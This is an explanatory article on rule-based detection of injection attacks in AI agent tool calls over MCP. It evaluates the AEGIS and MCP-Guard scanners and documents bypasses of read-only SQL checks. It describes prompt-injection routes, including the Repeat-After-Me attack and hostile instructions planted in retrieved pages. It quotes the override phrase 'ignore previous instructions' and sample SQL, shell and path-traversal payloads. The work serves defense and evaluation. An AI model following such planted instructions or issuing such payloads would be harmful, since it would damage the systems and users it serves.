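# Detection Rules for Injection Attacks in AI Agent Tool Calls

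## Tool calls, the five injection families and how a detection rule works

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions go through tools, which are ordinary functions that do things like look up a customer in a database, run a shell command or fetch a web page. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and gives a value for each of its inputs. The surrounding program turns that text into a function call. A tool's named inputs are its parameters, and the values given for them in a call are its arguments.

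Many tool call arguments end up in an interpreter, which here means a component that acts on them: a database, a shell, the file system, a client that fetches URLs, or a template engine that fills in documents. Injection is an attack in which a value meant as data changes what the interpreter does. Injection attacks and the use of rules to detect them are both much older than AI agents.

A detection rule applies a fixed test to a tool call and, depending on the result, allows the call, blocks it, or sends it to a person. Many rules are text patterns, which run quickly and which people can read and correct. It is harder to say whether they work on tool calls, because a string that is an attack in one tool can be normal input for another.

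### From the model's output to the interpreter

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with a tool named `find_customer`, and a user asks about an order by someone called O'Brien. The agent reaches the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools; a program that offers tools over it is an MCP server. In the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant page of the official specification, the core of the call looks like this:

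```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_customer",
    "arguments": { "name": "O'Brien" }
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool's name and the argument. A client library in the agent added the wrapping and sent the message to the server, which matched it to the right tool; NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, traces the same route. The server can now compare the arguments with the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters and their types. Then the tool's own code runs. If its author was careless, that code pastes the argument into the text of a query:

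```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and reports a syntax error. Even without an attack, a character in the argument has changed the structure of the query. An attacker could exploit the same flaw by choosing a string that produces a valid query the developer never wrote. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which some MCP servers insert model-generated arguments into SQL queries, or pass them to functions that run shell commands and program code, without checking them first.

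The schema does not protect against injection here, because `name` has the type "string" and every attack on it is also a string. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) builds a testing method on this observation. Two parameters may share a type even though one holds a file path and the other a URL. The path needs a check that it stays inside a particular folder, and the URL needs a check on where it leads, so they need different filters.

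A detector can sit at any of four points on the route. One is the agent's own code, where it can read the conversation and ask the user about a call. The specification advises clients to show users tool inputs before sending them and to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. But a check in the agent covers only that agent, and someone can bypass it by calling the server directly. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a lesson for security testers, points out that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them.

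A gateway, a program that relays traffic between clients and servers, can apply one set of rules to many tools. In the sample request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with the July 2026 version, HTTP headers carry the method and the tool's name, so a gateway can sort calls without opening the message body. A server may also mark particular parameters for copying into headers. In the specification's example, a tool named `execute_sql` has two parameters, `region` and `query`, and only `region` is marked. A gateway must therefore parse the body to inspect the query. It must also be on the path between client and server. When a tool server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text with the agent over standard input and output, there is no network traffic to inspect. In May 2026, the NSA assessed security proxies built for MCP as limited and still maturing.

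The tool server is the best placed of the four to check a value, because its developer can test the value in the form the interpreter will use. The specification also requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and the November version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) already had the same wording. This requirement does not guarantee that developers write the check, though. Ananto and colleagues ran 273 open-source servers and confirmed bugs of various kinds in 118 of them.

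Finally, a rule can run over logs. The NSA advises operators to record every tool call with its exact parameters. A rule that runs over logs does not block calls, so it can use broad patterns. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check and does not interrupt anyone's work.

### The five families

In SQL injection, a tool inserts an argument directly into the text of a database query, and part of the argument runs as SQL. For the `name` parameter above, the hostile argument `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quoted string and adds a condition that is always true, so the query returns every customer. The argument `O'Brien` is harmless, though it also contains the single quote that the attack relies on.

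In command injection, the interpreter is a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the argument adds a command or alters the one the developer intended. For example, a tool that looks up internet hosts expects an argument like `example.com`. If the tool passes `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` to a shell, the shell does the lookup and then prints the machine's list of user accounts, because a semicolon separates commands.

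A path traversal attack uses a file path that leads outside the folder a tool should stay in. An ordinary argument looks like `reports/march.txt`. In `../../etc/passwd`, each `..` means "the folder above", so the path goes up out of the tool's folder and then down to a system file.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker chooses an address for the server to fetch, and can use this to reach machines the attacker can't reach directly. A page-reading tool can safely fetch `https://example.com/news`. But `http://127.0.0.1:8080/admin` makes the server send the request to itself, and a service running there may trust any request from the same machine.

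Server-side template injection (SSTI) depends on a template engine, which fills gaps in a prepared text and usually evaluates small expressions as it does so. The flaw arises when an argument becomes part of the template instead of a value inserted into it. An engine that uses the `{{ }}` notation leaves `Dear Anna` unchanged but turns `{{7*7}}` into 49. An engine that evaluates an attacker's arithmetic may also run the attacker's code. Structural template injection, which *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) mentions among attacks on the model, has a similar name but doesn't involve a template engine. In that attack, the attacker plants control tokens in retrieved text so that the model confuses one speaker's words with another's.

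### How a harmful argument arises

A hostile user can simply ask the model for a tool call, and this may take little persuasion. In an attack that Ananto and colleagues call Repeat-After-Me, the attacker writes out a complete tool call, in the notation that the agent's software recognises, and asks the model to repeat it word for word. The software treats the repeated text as a call and runs it, so a well-formed call is not evidence that the model decided to make it. The researchers reproduced the attack in six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI.

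Prompt injection is text that a model reads as content but follows as an instruction. The user may not be the attacker. In the indirect form, which Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, email, document or code repository and waits for an agent to retrieve it. The results of one tool call enter the model's context before it writes the next, so a sentence in a customer's email can become an argument to a database tool two steps later.

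Some bad arguments are plain mistakes. The O'Brien query failed without an attacker, and a model asked to tidy a project could just as easily name the folder one level too high. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again. This helps when a date has the wrong format, but it is risky when a rule has just stopped an attack, because a model under an attacker's influence can also retry and use a detailed explanation of the refusal to work out what to change.

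Some tool calls don't come from a language model. He et al. note that attackers can exploit flaws in server code directly.

Ananto and colleagues conclude that a tool should treat every argument as potentially hostile, whatever its origin. This seems right for the tool's code. A rule that tests only the argument follows the same policy by default, since it has no information about the origin. The drawback is that it treats a string the user typed on purpose the same as one injected by a web page.

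### Data parameters and code parameters

In `execute_sql`, `region` is a data parameter, which should hold a plain value such as `us-west1`. `query` is a code parameter, which is meant to hold something the interpreter will execute. A rule that searches for SQL keywords makes sense on `region`, where `SELECT` should not appear, but on `query` it would flag every legitimate call.

Tool calls differ from web forms mainly in that agents often have tools whose whole purpose is to run queries, commands or scripts. Someone who types SQL into the surname field of a web form is almost certainly attempting an attack, so a firewall can treat the text as suspicious wherever it occurs. If the same filter is applied to an agent's tool calls, it will constantly find its trigger strings in legitimate calls.

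The confusion also affects researchers' test tools. Ananto and colleagues compared their own tester, *ToFu*, with VIPER-MCP, a system in which an AI agent tries to steer tools into harmful operations. VIPER-MCP confirmed 11 exploits, including four on servers where *ToFu* had reported nothing. All four were in tools designed to run code supplied by the caller. One of these tools runs AppleScript, the macOS scripting language. VIPER-MCP's agent sent it a script that printed the account file, and VIPER-MCP's automated judge accepted this as an exploit. *ToFu* ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because it treats running a supplied script as the tool's intended function.

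That way of counting bugs is hard to fault, since no value meant as data changed anything and so no injection took place in the tool. It is less useful to someone defending a running agent. If a poisoned web page led the model to send that script, the harm is real even though the tool is sound. For a code parameter, a defender has to decide whether this agent should be allowed to run this code. Keywords alone are rarely enough to decide that. Limits on what the code can access work better, such as a database account that can read a few tables and write to none.

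Someone also has to decide what kind of value each parameter takes. *ToFu* uses a language model to read each tool's name and descriptions and pick suitable checks from a stock of 74. When Ananto and colleagues switched on all 74 for every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports were false on the tools flagged only under this setting. This result comes from a test tool rather than a live detector, but the mechanism carries over, because a check on the wrong kind of parameter mostly flags normal use. Descriptions are still an imperfect guide, because the server's author writes them and a parameter named `filter` may take a single word in one tool and a fragment of SQL in another.

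### Patterns, verdicts and measures

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In `\.\./`, each backslash makes the dot after it literal (a bare dot would match any character), so the pattern matches two dots and a slash anywhere in a value. A defender turns the pattern into a rule by specifying which parameters to check and what to do on a match. For example, a rule could block any call in which a file path parameter matches `\.\./`. He et al. recommend similar alerts for `../` in path arguments, shell special characters and unusually large inputs.

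The rule catches `../../etc/passwd` but misses `/etc/passwd`, which names the same file from the top of the file system and contains no dots. It also blocks `drafts/../final.txt`, a harmless path that enters a folder and leaves it again. Both errors occur because the rule checks how the path is spelled rather than where it leads. Canonicalisation fixes this by converting the different spellings of a value to one standard form before any test. The defender can then check whether the path is inside the permitted folder.

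That question also changes the rule from a blocklist to an allowlist. The `../` pattern is a blocklist and refuses only what it lists, whereas a test for "inside this folder" is an allowlist and refuses anything it doesn't explicitly accept, including spellings nobody foresaw. Allowlists suit parameters with few valid values, such as `region`, but are hard to write for free text.

A detection pattern can itself be a weakness, because some patterns force the matching engine through an enormous number of partial matches on certain inputs. He et al. report such a flaw in the protocol's TypeScript development kit, where a crafted string could tie up the processor until the server stalled. Attackers could exploit a badly built pattern in a detector the same way.

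When a rule matches, the system gives one of three verdicts: allow lets the call proceed, block refuses it, and review holds it until a person decides. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. But review is less useful for doubtful cases when the rule is often wrong, because people who see mostly harmless requests learn to click "yes".

Three measures describe this. The false positive rate is the share of harmless calls that the rule flags. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are attacks. Take an invented day with 1,000 tool calls, 20 of them attacks:

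| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The rule catches 16 of 20 attacks, a recall of 80%. It also flags 49 of 980 harmless requests, a false positive rate of only 5%. Of the 65 requests it flags, 16 are attacks, so its precision is about 25%. If the verdict is review, the person on duty has to check all 65 requests, including the 49 harmless ones.

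In a laboratory test with 500 attacks and 500 harmless calls, the same rule, with the same recall and false positive rate, flags 400 attacks and 25 harmless calls, so its precision rises to 94%. Precision rises only because attacks make up a larger share of the sample, and that share is usually far higher in test collections than in the calls a working agent meets. A published precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of attacks in the test set. The false positive rate in turn depends on what sort of harmless calls the testers chose. When a rule has three verdicts, the results also depend on whether the testers counted "review" as a flag.

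### How many flaws are on record

He et al. offer a first count of known MCP flaws. They searched the CVE catalogue of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" between January 2025 and February 2026 and found 119 records, or 108 without duplicates and void entries. They excluded 72 because "MCP" meant something else, as it does in chip packaging and Linux kernel drivers. They also excluded 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24 validated vulnerabilities.

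Of these 24 flaws, 7 are command injection, 5 are path traversal and 4 are remote code execution, which together make up two thirds of the set. The label "remote code execution" describes what the attacker gains more than how. Three of the flaws are in Anthropic's own server for the version-control program Git. Twenty-one are rated Critical or High, though flaws that get reported and published are likely to be worse than average.

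The collection has only 24 entries, and the paper describes it as a starting point, not a benchmark. At least one omission is conspicuous: CVE-2025-49596, a remote code execution flaw in the MCP Inspector (a tool for testing servers), which the paper mentions and the NSA uses as an example. Some entries also don't involve a tool call. By the paper's labels, all five path traversals are in servers, but only two of the seven command injections are. Another command injection is in Orval, a program that generates code from descriptions of web services. A malicious description was enough to trigger it, so a detection rule would have had no tool arguments to inspect.

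The set has no category for SQL injection, SSRF or template injection, but these may not be rare. Ananto and colleagues ran servers, fed them hostile inputs and confirmed 253 bugs, with a quite different balance of types. They found 64 path traversals and 7 cases of SSRF, but only 3 of command injection. Most of the rest involved unescaped output and forged log entries. They found no SQL injection either, even though code that executes SQL appeared in about 20% of the Python projects they examined and 15% of the JavaScript ones. Their method may explain part of this. It needs working tools, and servers that required outside credentials or a live backend often dropped out of the test, which probably removed many of the tools that use a database.

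## AEGIS and MCP-Guard: two pattern scanners and their test results

AEGIS and MCP-Guard are pattern scanners that research groups built for tool calls and tested on their own test sets. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) presents a firewall that inspects each call before it runs. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy for MCP traffic whose first stage is a set of patterns. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test, and MCP-Guard's SQL detector caught 96.7% of SQL injections. Both results depend a good deal on what the teams chose to include in their test sets.

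### How AEGIS handles a call

A developer adds AEGIS to an agent with two lines of code that load a small library. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway, which returns a verdict. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted. They acknowledge that AEGIS, like any check in the agent's own code, doesn't cover calls that reach a tool by another route.

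The gateway first collects the strings in the arguments. Tool arguments are often nested, as in this call to an imaginary search tool:

```json
{ "filter": { "any": [ { "value": "../../etc/passwd" } ] } }
```

A check of only the top-level values would find no strings here. AEGIS searches nested objects and lists to a depth of 32 and collects at most 10,000 strings, so that an attacker can't tie up the gateway with an enormous argument. If it stops the search early, it marks the call as suspicious. In the tests, it found attacks at depths 9 and 20, and it marked a call with an attack at depth 50 as suspicious. Hardly any harmless calls are 32 levels deep. Harmless calls are more likely to exceed the string limit, since a tool that imports 2,000 spreadsheet rows with six text cells each receives 12,000 strings.

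The gateway then compares every string with 22 patterns in seven categories:

| Category | Patterns | What they cover | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7 | `OR` conditions, `UNION`, time delays, hex, `CONCAT`, stacked queries | 11 |
| Path traversal | 4 | `../`, URL-encoded and double-encoded forms, null bytes | 7 |
| Shell injection | 4 | special characters, `curl` or `wget` with a URL, `${IFS}`, process substitution | 8 |
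| Prompt injection | 3 | phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | 11 |
| Sensitive files | 2 | 14 paths, including password files and SSH keys | 6 |
| Data exfiltration | 1 | more than 5 KB of data together with an external URL | 2 |
| Personal data | 1 | 11 types, including email addresses and card numbers | none |

Another three attacks tested deep nesting. A stacked query adds a second SQL statement after a semicolon. A time delay lets an attacker infer an answer from how long the database takes to respond. `${IFS}` is a shell variable that can stand in for a space. For path traversal, AEGIS lists encoded spellings as extra patterns, while other detectors decode the value before matching.

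The table has no category for server-side request forgery or template injection. The exfiltration pattern doesn't apply to `http://127.0.0.1:8080/admin` because the address is short and internal, and no listed technique covers `{{7*7}}`. Someone whose agent fetches web pages or fills in templates would have to write rules for these attacks separately.

In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues publish, the scanning step receives the tool's name and a list of strings but not the parameter names, so it can't treat a data parameter such as `region` differently from a code parameter such as `query`. To classify a call, AEGIS gives priority to the content of the arguments, then to keywords in the tool's name, and last to a server setting. This order stops an attacker from disguising a database call by giving the tool an innocent name. However, AEGIS can misclassify a note-taking tool as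 a database tool when someone saves a note about SQL.

### Policies and verdicts

Parameter names come back in at the third step, where the gateway checks the call against policies. A policy is written in JSON Schema, the same notation that MCP tools use to describe their parameters. One of the published examples should keep a database tool read-only, and its core is this:

```json
"not": {
  "properties": {
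    "query": {
      "pattern": "INSERT|UPDATE|DELETE|DROP|ALTER|CREATE|TRUNCATE"
    }
  }
}
```

The policy rejects a call if `query` contains any of the seven words, so it stops `DROP TABLE audit_log`. It also stops `SELECT * FROM audit_log WHERE action = 'DELETE'`, a read-only query that someone investigating lost data would run. A defender who adapts the example should add word boundaries, so that `CREATE` doesn't match a column name like `CREATED_AT`, and should make the match ignore letter case, as SQL does.

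The example has a less obvious flaw. JSON Schema treats a condition on a property as met when the property is missing, and the `not` reverses that result. If the policy applied to `find_customer`, a call with a `name` and no `query` would therefore violate it. Adding `"required": ["query"]` inside the `not` fixes this. The listing is an illustration and the installed policies may differ, but the mistake is easy to make, and a test containing only attacks would not reveal it.

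JSON Schema can also express allowlists, such as a fixed list of regions for `region`. No such list exists for `query`, so the published example checks it for forbidden words instead.

AEGIS blocks any call that breaks a policy. If a call breaks no policy but matches a pattern with high or critical risk, AEGIS holds it for human review. It allows all other calls. While a call is held, the agent runs no tools and sends the model no further requests until the reviewer decides or five minutes pass. In the published samples, AEGIS holds a command that deletes a running service and a customer email containing a social security number, although the caption describes the email call as allowed.

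By this logic, a pattern match alone never blocks a call. Yet in the samples, AEGIS blocks a stacked query, an encoded path traversal and an attempt to read an SSH key, and the replies list only the matched patterns. Presumably a policy was also active for each. Without equivalent policies, an operator would probably see these calls held for review instead of blocked. Yuan and colleagues also don't state whether a held call counts as "blocked" in the score of 48 out of 48.

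### What the AEGIS tests support

Yuan and colleagues ran 500 harmless calls through AEGIS, including `SELECT` queries, file reads, API requests and text processing. AEGIS flagged six of them, a false positive rate of 1.2%. All six were legitimate SQL queries with `OR` in the `WHERE` clause, the part of a query that sets conditions. A query for customers in either of two regions has that form:

```sql
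SELECT name FROM customers WHERE region = 'US' OR region = 'CA'
```

The errors follow from applying the pattern to a code parameter, where `OR` is ordinary grammar.

The scanner raised 6 false alarms in 500 harmless calls. If those calls are a random sample of an agent's harmless calls, the true false-alarm rate is between about 0.5% and 2.6% at 95% confidence. An agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would then set off between about 50 and 260 false alarms, a wide range for anyone planning how many reviewers to employ.

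The bigger uncertainty is the mix of calls in the sample. Yuan and colleagues drew it from "production-like workflows" and don't report how many of the 500 calls were SQL queries, or how many of those contained `OR`. If 100 were SQL queries, the error rate for SQL was 6%, and if only 12 of those contained `OR`, the pattern stopped half of them. The rate could be many times higher than 1.2% for an agent that answers business questions from a database, while an agent that only reads files might trigger almost none of these errors. Other tools could add different errors. The personal-data pattern matches any email address, and every call to an email tool contains one, so if a single address is enough to raise the risk to high, all outgoing mail would wait for a reviewer.

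Yuan and colleagues propose to handle the `OR` errors with server-side overrides for particular tools, without switching off the rule everywhere. This is sensible in principle, but they rank these overrides below the argument's content in priority and don't explain how an override would then cancel a match on that content.

The attack results support a weaker conclusion. If the 48 attacks were a random sample, catching all of them would put recall above about 93%, again at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives about 72% for the 11 SQL injections and about 59% for the 7 path traversals. These limits don't strictly apply, because the attacks weren't chosen at random. The team took techniques from earlier agent benchmarks and from lists published by OWASP, a software security foundation, then tested them against patterns it had written itself. The types of attack in the suite closely match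 the types of pattern in the scanner.

Such a suite is still useful for checking that the patterns do what their designers intended, and rerunning it after every change would show whether an edit had broken one. It can't estimate the share of attacks that the designers failed to think of, even with ten times as many attacks chosen in the same way. Yuan and colleagues concede that AEGIS may miss new variants and suggest replacing the patterns with a system that learns normal behaviour. They also chart AEGIS's coverage beside that of AgentDojo and ToolEmu, but these are test environments for agents and don't stop live calls, so the comparison has little bearing on how well AEGIS detects attacks.

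The evidence on speed is better. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The labels on the accompanying chart differ slightly, with a median of 8.1 and a 99th percentile of 20.8. Either way, the delay is tiny compared with the seconds a language model takes to write the call. A gateway on another continent would add more delay, but the patterns themselves take little time to run.

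### MCP-Guard's patterns on ordinary arguments

The first stage of MCP-Guard has seven detectors. Two look for SQL injection and shell injection, and a third looks for the names of sensitive files. The others look for prompt injection, suspicious tags in tool descriptions, calls that imitate another server, and references to outside servers that the operator hasn't approved. If a detector finds a high-risk match, MCP-Guard blocks the input immediately. Everything else goes on to a neural network and, where needed, to a language model.

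Like AEGIS, MCP-Guard has no detector for template injection or server-side request forgery. Its check for outside servers uses an allowlist, but it isn't a request forgery detector because its published patterns search for literal phrases such as `external-server` and `third-party-api`, which a real address need not contain.

Xing and colleagues publish sample patterns, so a reader can try them by hand. In the main SQL pattern, `OR` and `AND` stand in braces that look like a leftover from typesetting. Without the braces it reads:

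```text
(--|\bOR\b|\bAND\b).*(=|LIKE)
```

The first group matches `OR`, `AND` or two hyphens, which begin a comment in SQL. Each `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the `AND` in `BRAND` doesn't match. `.*` then allows any characters, and the last group matches an equals sign or the word `LIKE`. The pattern matches the textbook attack `x' OR '1'='1`.

The samples in the AEGIS paper include a harmless query for customers in one region, which AEGIS allowed. MCP-Guard's pattern doesn't match it either, because an equals sign alone isn't enough. Now suppose the user wants only active customers:

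```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE region = 'US' AND active = 1
```

The pattern matches `AND`, skips over `active` and finds the equals sign. SQL queries normally combine two conditions this way, so the pattern would flag a large share of everyday queries in a `query` parameter. AEGIS's known weakness concerns `OR`, which is probably less common than `AND` in business queries.

The same pattern misses the attack that Yuan and colleagues use as their main example, `SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --`. The query contains two hyphens, but the pattern also requires an equals sign or `LIKE` later in the text, and nothing follows the hyphens. The pattern is designed for one classic attack, which uses a condition that is always true, but deleting a table requires no condition. Xing and colleagues give their patterns as examples, so another rule in the detector may catch this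 attack.

The SQL detector also contains patterns that aren't for SQL. One of them, `on\w+\s*=`, presumably targets web page code such as `onclick=`, which can run a script in a browser. The pattern doesn't require `on` to be at the start of a word, so it would also flag a query for March sales that contains `month = 3`. Xing and colleagues dropped this pattern from their examples in a later revision of the paper.

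The shell detector searches for the names of programs. In the revised paper its pattern is:

```text
\b(sh|bash|curl|rm|wget|chmod)\b
```

Suppose an agent saves a code change through a Git tool with the commit message "Replace rm with a safe delete function". The message is a note for other programmers, and no shell needs to run it. The detector still flags the call because `rm` is a separate word, and the pattern's word boundaries only prevent matches inside words like "form" or "alarm". On a parameter that takes whole shell commands, the pattern would also flag routine downloads and clean-ups.

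The host lookup attack `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` contains none of the six names, but MCP-Guard would still catch it because its detector for sensitive files lists `/etc/passwd`. That match doesn't depend on the semicolon. The published patterns match text in the second command, although the underlying flaw is that a second command can run.

### Why 96.7% became 38.9%

Xing and colleagues report a recall of 96.72% for the SQL detector alone and 38.89% for the whole first stage. The two figures come from different tests, which is why the stage can have a lower recall than one of its own detectors even though it blocks on any match.

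The first figure comes from testing the SQL detector on SQL injections and harmless samples only. The published percentages are consistent with the detector catching 118 of 122 attacks and flagging 5 of 122 harmless samples. The second figure comes from testing all the detectors together on a validation set with every kind of attack. The percentages for this test are consistent with the stage catching 168 of 432 attacks and flagging 4 of 621 harmless samples.

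Only 128 of the 70,448 attacks in the team's benchmark, MCP-AttackBench, are SQL injections, while 68,172 are jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The team selected 2,153 attacks for training and testing. Even if these included all 128 SQL injections, a perfect SQL detector would add only about six percentage points to the overall recall. A prompt injection in plain English may contain no symbol or keyword for a pattern to match.

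The mix of attacks probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Excluding jailbreak prompts, the benchmark has 2,276 attacks, and 1,615 of them belong to five kinds that each have their own detector. Measured separately, each of these detectors had a recall of at least 96.7%. If the selected attacks had roughly the same mix, those detectors should have caught more than two thirds of them, but the stage caught only 39%. Xing and colleagues also tightened the keywords for the combined stage, which may account for much of the difference.

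The false alarms fit that reading. Tested alone, the SQL detector flagged about 4% of its harmless samples and the shell detector about 8%, but the stage flagged only 0.6%. Adding detectors can't remove alarms, so the stage must have used different rules or been tested on different data. Stricter keywords would lower both the false alarms and the recall. The 96.7% recall comes from testing the SQL detector alone, and the 38.9% covers many kinds of attack, so neither figure gives the SQL detector's recall inside the stage.

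The test also suggests how much the patterns add to the neural network behind them. By the same kind of calculation, the network alone caught 404 of the 432 attacks and flagged 14 harmless samples. Adding the patterns raised those counts to 406 and 17, and cut the average time per input from 55 to 49 milliseconds. Patterns don't need training data, but that brought very little benefit in this test. Xing and colleagues had trained the network on other samples from the same collection, so it might do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

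These figures have been stable since the first version of August 2025. The later revision repeats the stage's recall and precision, rounded to 38.9% and 97.7%. The abstract of the version that appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports the same benchmark size and the same 96.01% accuracy for the neural network.

### Harmless samples that contain no queries

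The 621 harmless samples come from a set of 3,105 tool descriptions, which tell a model what a tool does, such as "Returns the weather forecast for a city". The whole system focuses mainly on this kind of text. In the last stage, it instructs the language model to judge a "tool description" and doesn't mention the arguments in a call.

These samples suit a scanner that checks descriptions before an operator installs a tool, but they reveal little about arguments. A weather tool's description rarely contains `AND` followed by an equals sign, whereas an SQL query with two conditions usually does. The result of 4 flags in 621 samples is fairly precise, with a 95% range of about 0.2% to 1.6%, but it measures only how often the patterns match descriptive English. The rate on a `query` parameter could be 30%, and this test would not detect it. The AEGIS test was better in this respect because its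 harmless calls included real `SELECT` queries, which exposed the problem with `OR`.

In the revised paper, Xing and colleagues add tests on benchmarks from other groups, which deals with the objection that they had chosen all the attacks themselves. With Llama 3 8B, one of the language models they tried, the full system caught 93.1% of the attacks in AgentDefense-Bench and 90% of those in MCPSecBench, with a precision of 100% on both. But on each benchmark the accuracy (the share of all samples judged correctly) equals the recall (the share of attacks caught). With no false alarms, that can happen only if the test contained almost no harmless samples. A scanner that blocked every call would also have a precision of 100% on such a test, and a higher recall.

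A defender can get a more useful false positive rate by running the patterns over an agent's own logged calls and counting the matches separately for each parameter. Two hundred harmless `query` arguments would be enough to reveal a rule that blocks half of them, and a separate count for `region` would show whether the same rule is worth keeping there.

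## SQL injection: database servers that check only how a query begins

`mcp-database-server` is an open-source MCP server that connects agents to SQLite, SQL Server, PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. One of its tools, `read_query`, takes a complete SQL query as its argument and should only read data. The tool therefore has to tell queries that read from queries that write, and its developers did this with one condition:

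```js
if (!query.trim().toLowerCase().startsWith("select")) {
  // refuse the call
}
```

The code strips spaces from both ends of the query, ignores letter case and compares the first six letters with `select`. This is an allowlist with one entry, applied only to the first word. The rest of the query goes to the database unchecked.

### Two advisories and no fix

OSV's security advisory *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (September 2025) describes two ways to bypass the check on PostgreSQL. The flaw, CVE-2025-59333, has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. The PostgreSQL driver accepts several statements in one call if semicolons separate them, so a query can begin with `SELECT` and then insert or delete rows. A single `SELECT` can also call functions that change data or control the database server.

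Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it with three queries. The first runs for five minutes. The second, sent through `read_query`, lists the queries in progress and gives the first one's process number. The third passes that number to `pg_terminate_backend`, which ends the first query's session and stops the query. Each is a single statement that begins with `SELECT`, so a ban on semicolons would not have blocked them. The second query also returns the text of other people's queries, which the advisory counts as a leak.

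getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* reports a second flaw, GHSA-2gc7-7mj4-79wg, in the server's MySQL code, and gives it a severity of 8.8. By default MySQL treats the text of a call as one statement. The server turns on an option named `multipleStatements`, which lifts that limit, and relies on the same six-letter comparison for protection. The finder's example is a harmless `SELECT` followed by a `DROP TABLE`. He submitted the advisory on 6 April 2026, got no reply from the maintainer and went public a week later. On 19 April it was still in triage at GitHub and had no CVE number.

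The example may not work as described. The MySQL code, as reproduced by Glama, a directory of MCP servers, switches the option on. But its function for reading rows calls the driver's `execute()`, and only a separate batch function calls `query()`. In this driver, `execute()` normally creates a prepared statement, which the database parses before running it. MySQL limits prepared statements to a single statement, according to *Multiple Statement Execution Support*, a page of its official manual. If `read_query` creates a prepared statement, MySQL would reject the two-statement text. The finder asserts that both statements run but publishes no test against a live database. The option is still a hazard, because a developer who later replaced `execute()` with `query()` would unknowingly remove the last obstacle. Attacks that call functions with side effects don't need the option.

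Neither flaw had a fix on 30 May 2026, when Ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, last recorded the server's status. The newest release was still 1.1.0, from May 2025, and people had downloaded the package about 3,800 times in the previous month. The index listed only the 2025 advisory, as does GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Executeautomation/Database-Server package* (2025). A dependency scanner that draws on such lists would flag the package, but someone who uses the package only with MySQL might dismiss a warning that is mostly about PostgreSQL.

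The prefix check also refuses harmless queries. Agents often start reporting queries with `WITH`, which names an intermediate result before the main `SELECT`, and they sometimes put a comment on the first line. Adding `with` to the accepted words would make the check accept some deletions, because PostgreSQL allows a `DELETE` inside a `WITH` clause.

### A blocklist behind the prefix check

ProxySQL, a program that relays traffic between applications and MySQL databases, had a stricter check on its own read-only tool. Sawicki explains in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool converted the query to capitals, refused it if it contained any of a fixed list of dangerous words, and then required an accepted first word such as `SELECT`. But the connection allowed several statements in one query, so Sawicki sent a `SELECT` followed by a statement that renamed a table. The list did not cover renaming, or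 several other statements that lock tables or end sessions.

The tool reported success and returned only the result of the `SELECT`, so the response did not show the change. The next call failed with the error "Commands out of sync" because the second statement's result was still unread on the connection. A defender can search logs for that error after a read-only call. Sawicki gives 4.0.9 as the fixed version.

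Akamai, a network security company, reviewed several other database servers for agents and found similar flaws in those for Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba's RDS service. It attributes the flaws to missing or faulty validation between the MCP server and the database.

### Five kinds of SQL rule

A gateway in front of such a server could apply the usual SQL patterns. AgentShield's *Rules Reference* documents a guard that checks tool calls against 39 built-in rules, five of them for SQL. The table compares the guard's defaults with five common types of rule and gives a legitimate query that an agent might write for each type.

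| Rule type | AgentShield's default | What it catches | A legitimate query that trips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement separators | send to a person | a second statement after a semicolon | `UPDATE notes SET body = 'Rang; no reply; try Monday' WHERE id = 7` |
| Comment marks | block | `Smith' --`, which cuts off the rest of the developer's query | any query with `-- revenue by month` as its first line |
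| Always-true conditions | no rule listed | `x' OR '1'='1` | `SELECT id FROM orders WHERE 1=1 AND region = 'US'` |
| `UNION` | block | a second `SELECT` that adds rows from another table | `SELECT id FROM orders UNION ALL SELECT id FROM orders_2025` |
| Time delays | no rule listed | a call to a function such as `pg_sleep` | `SELECT pg_sleep(30)`, to wait between two checks on a long job |

AgentShield's separator rule looks for several semicolons in one argument. This is a poor substitute for counting statements, because a semicolon at the end of a query separates nothing and one inside quotation marks is just text. Some tools also accept batches on purpose. The Mintlify-hosted guide to DBHub, another database server, shows a call that takes 100 from one account, adds it to a second and reads both balances. AgentShield would hold this call for review, which is reasonable for a payment but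 inconvenient when an agent sends batches all day.

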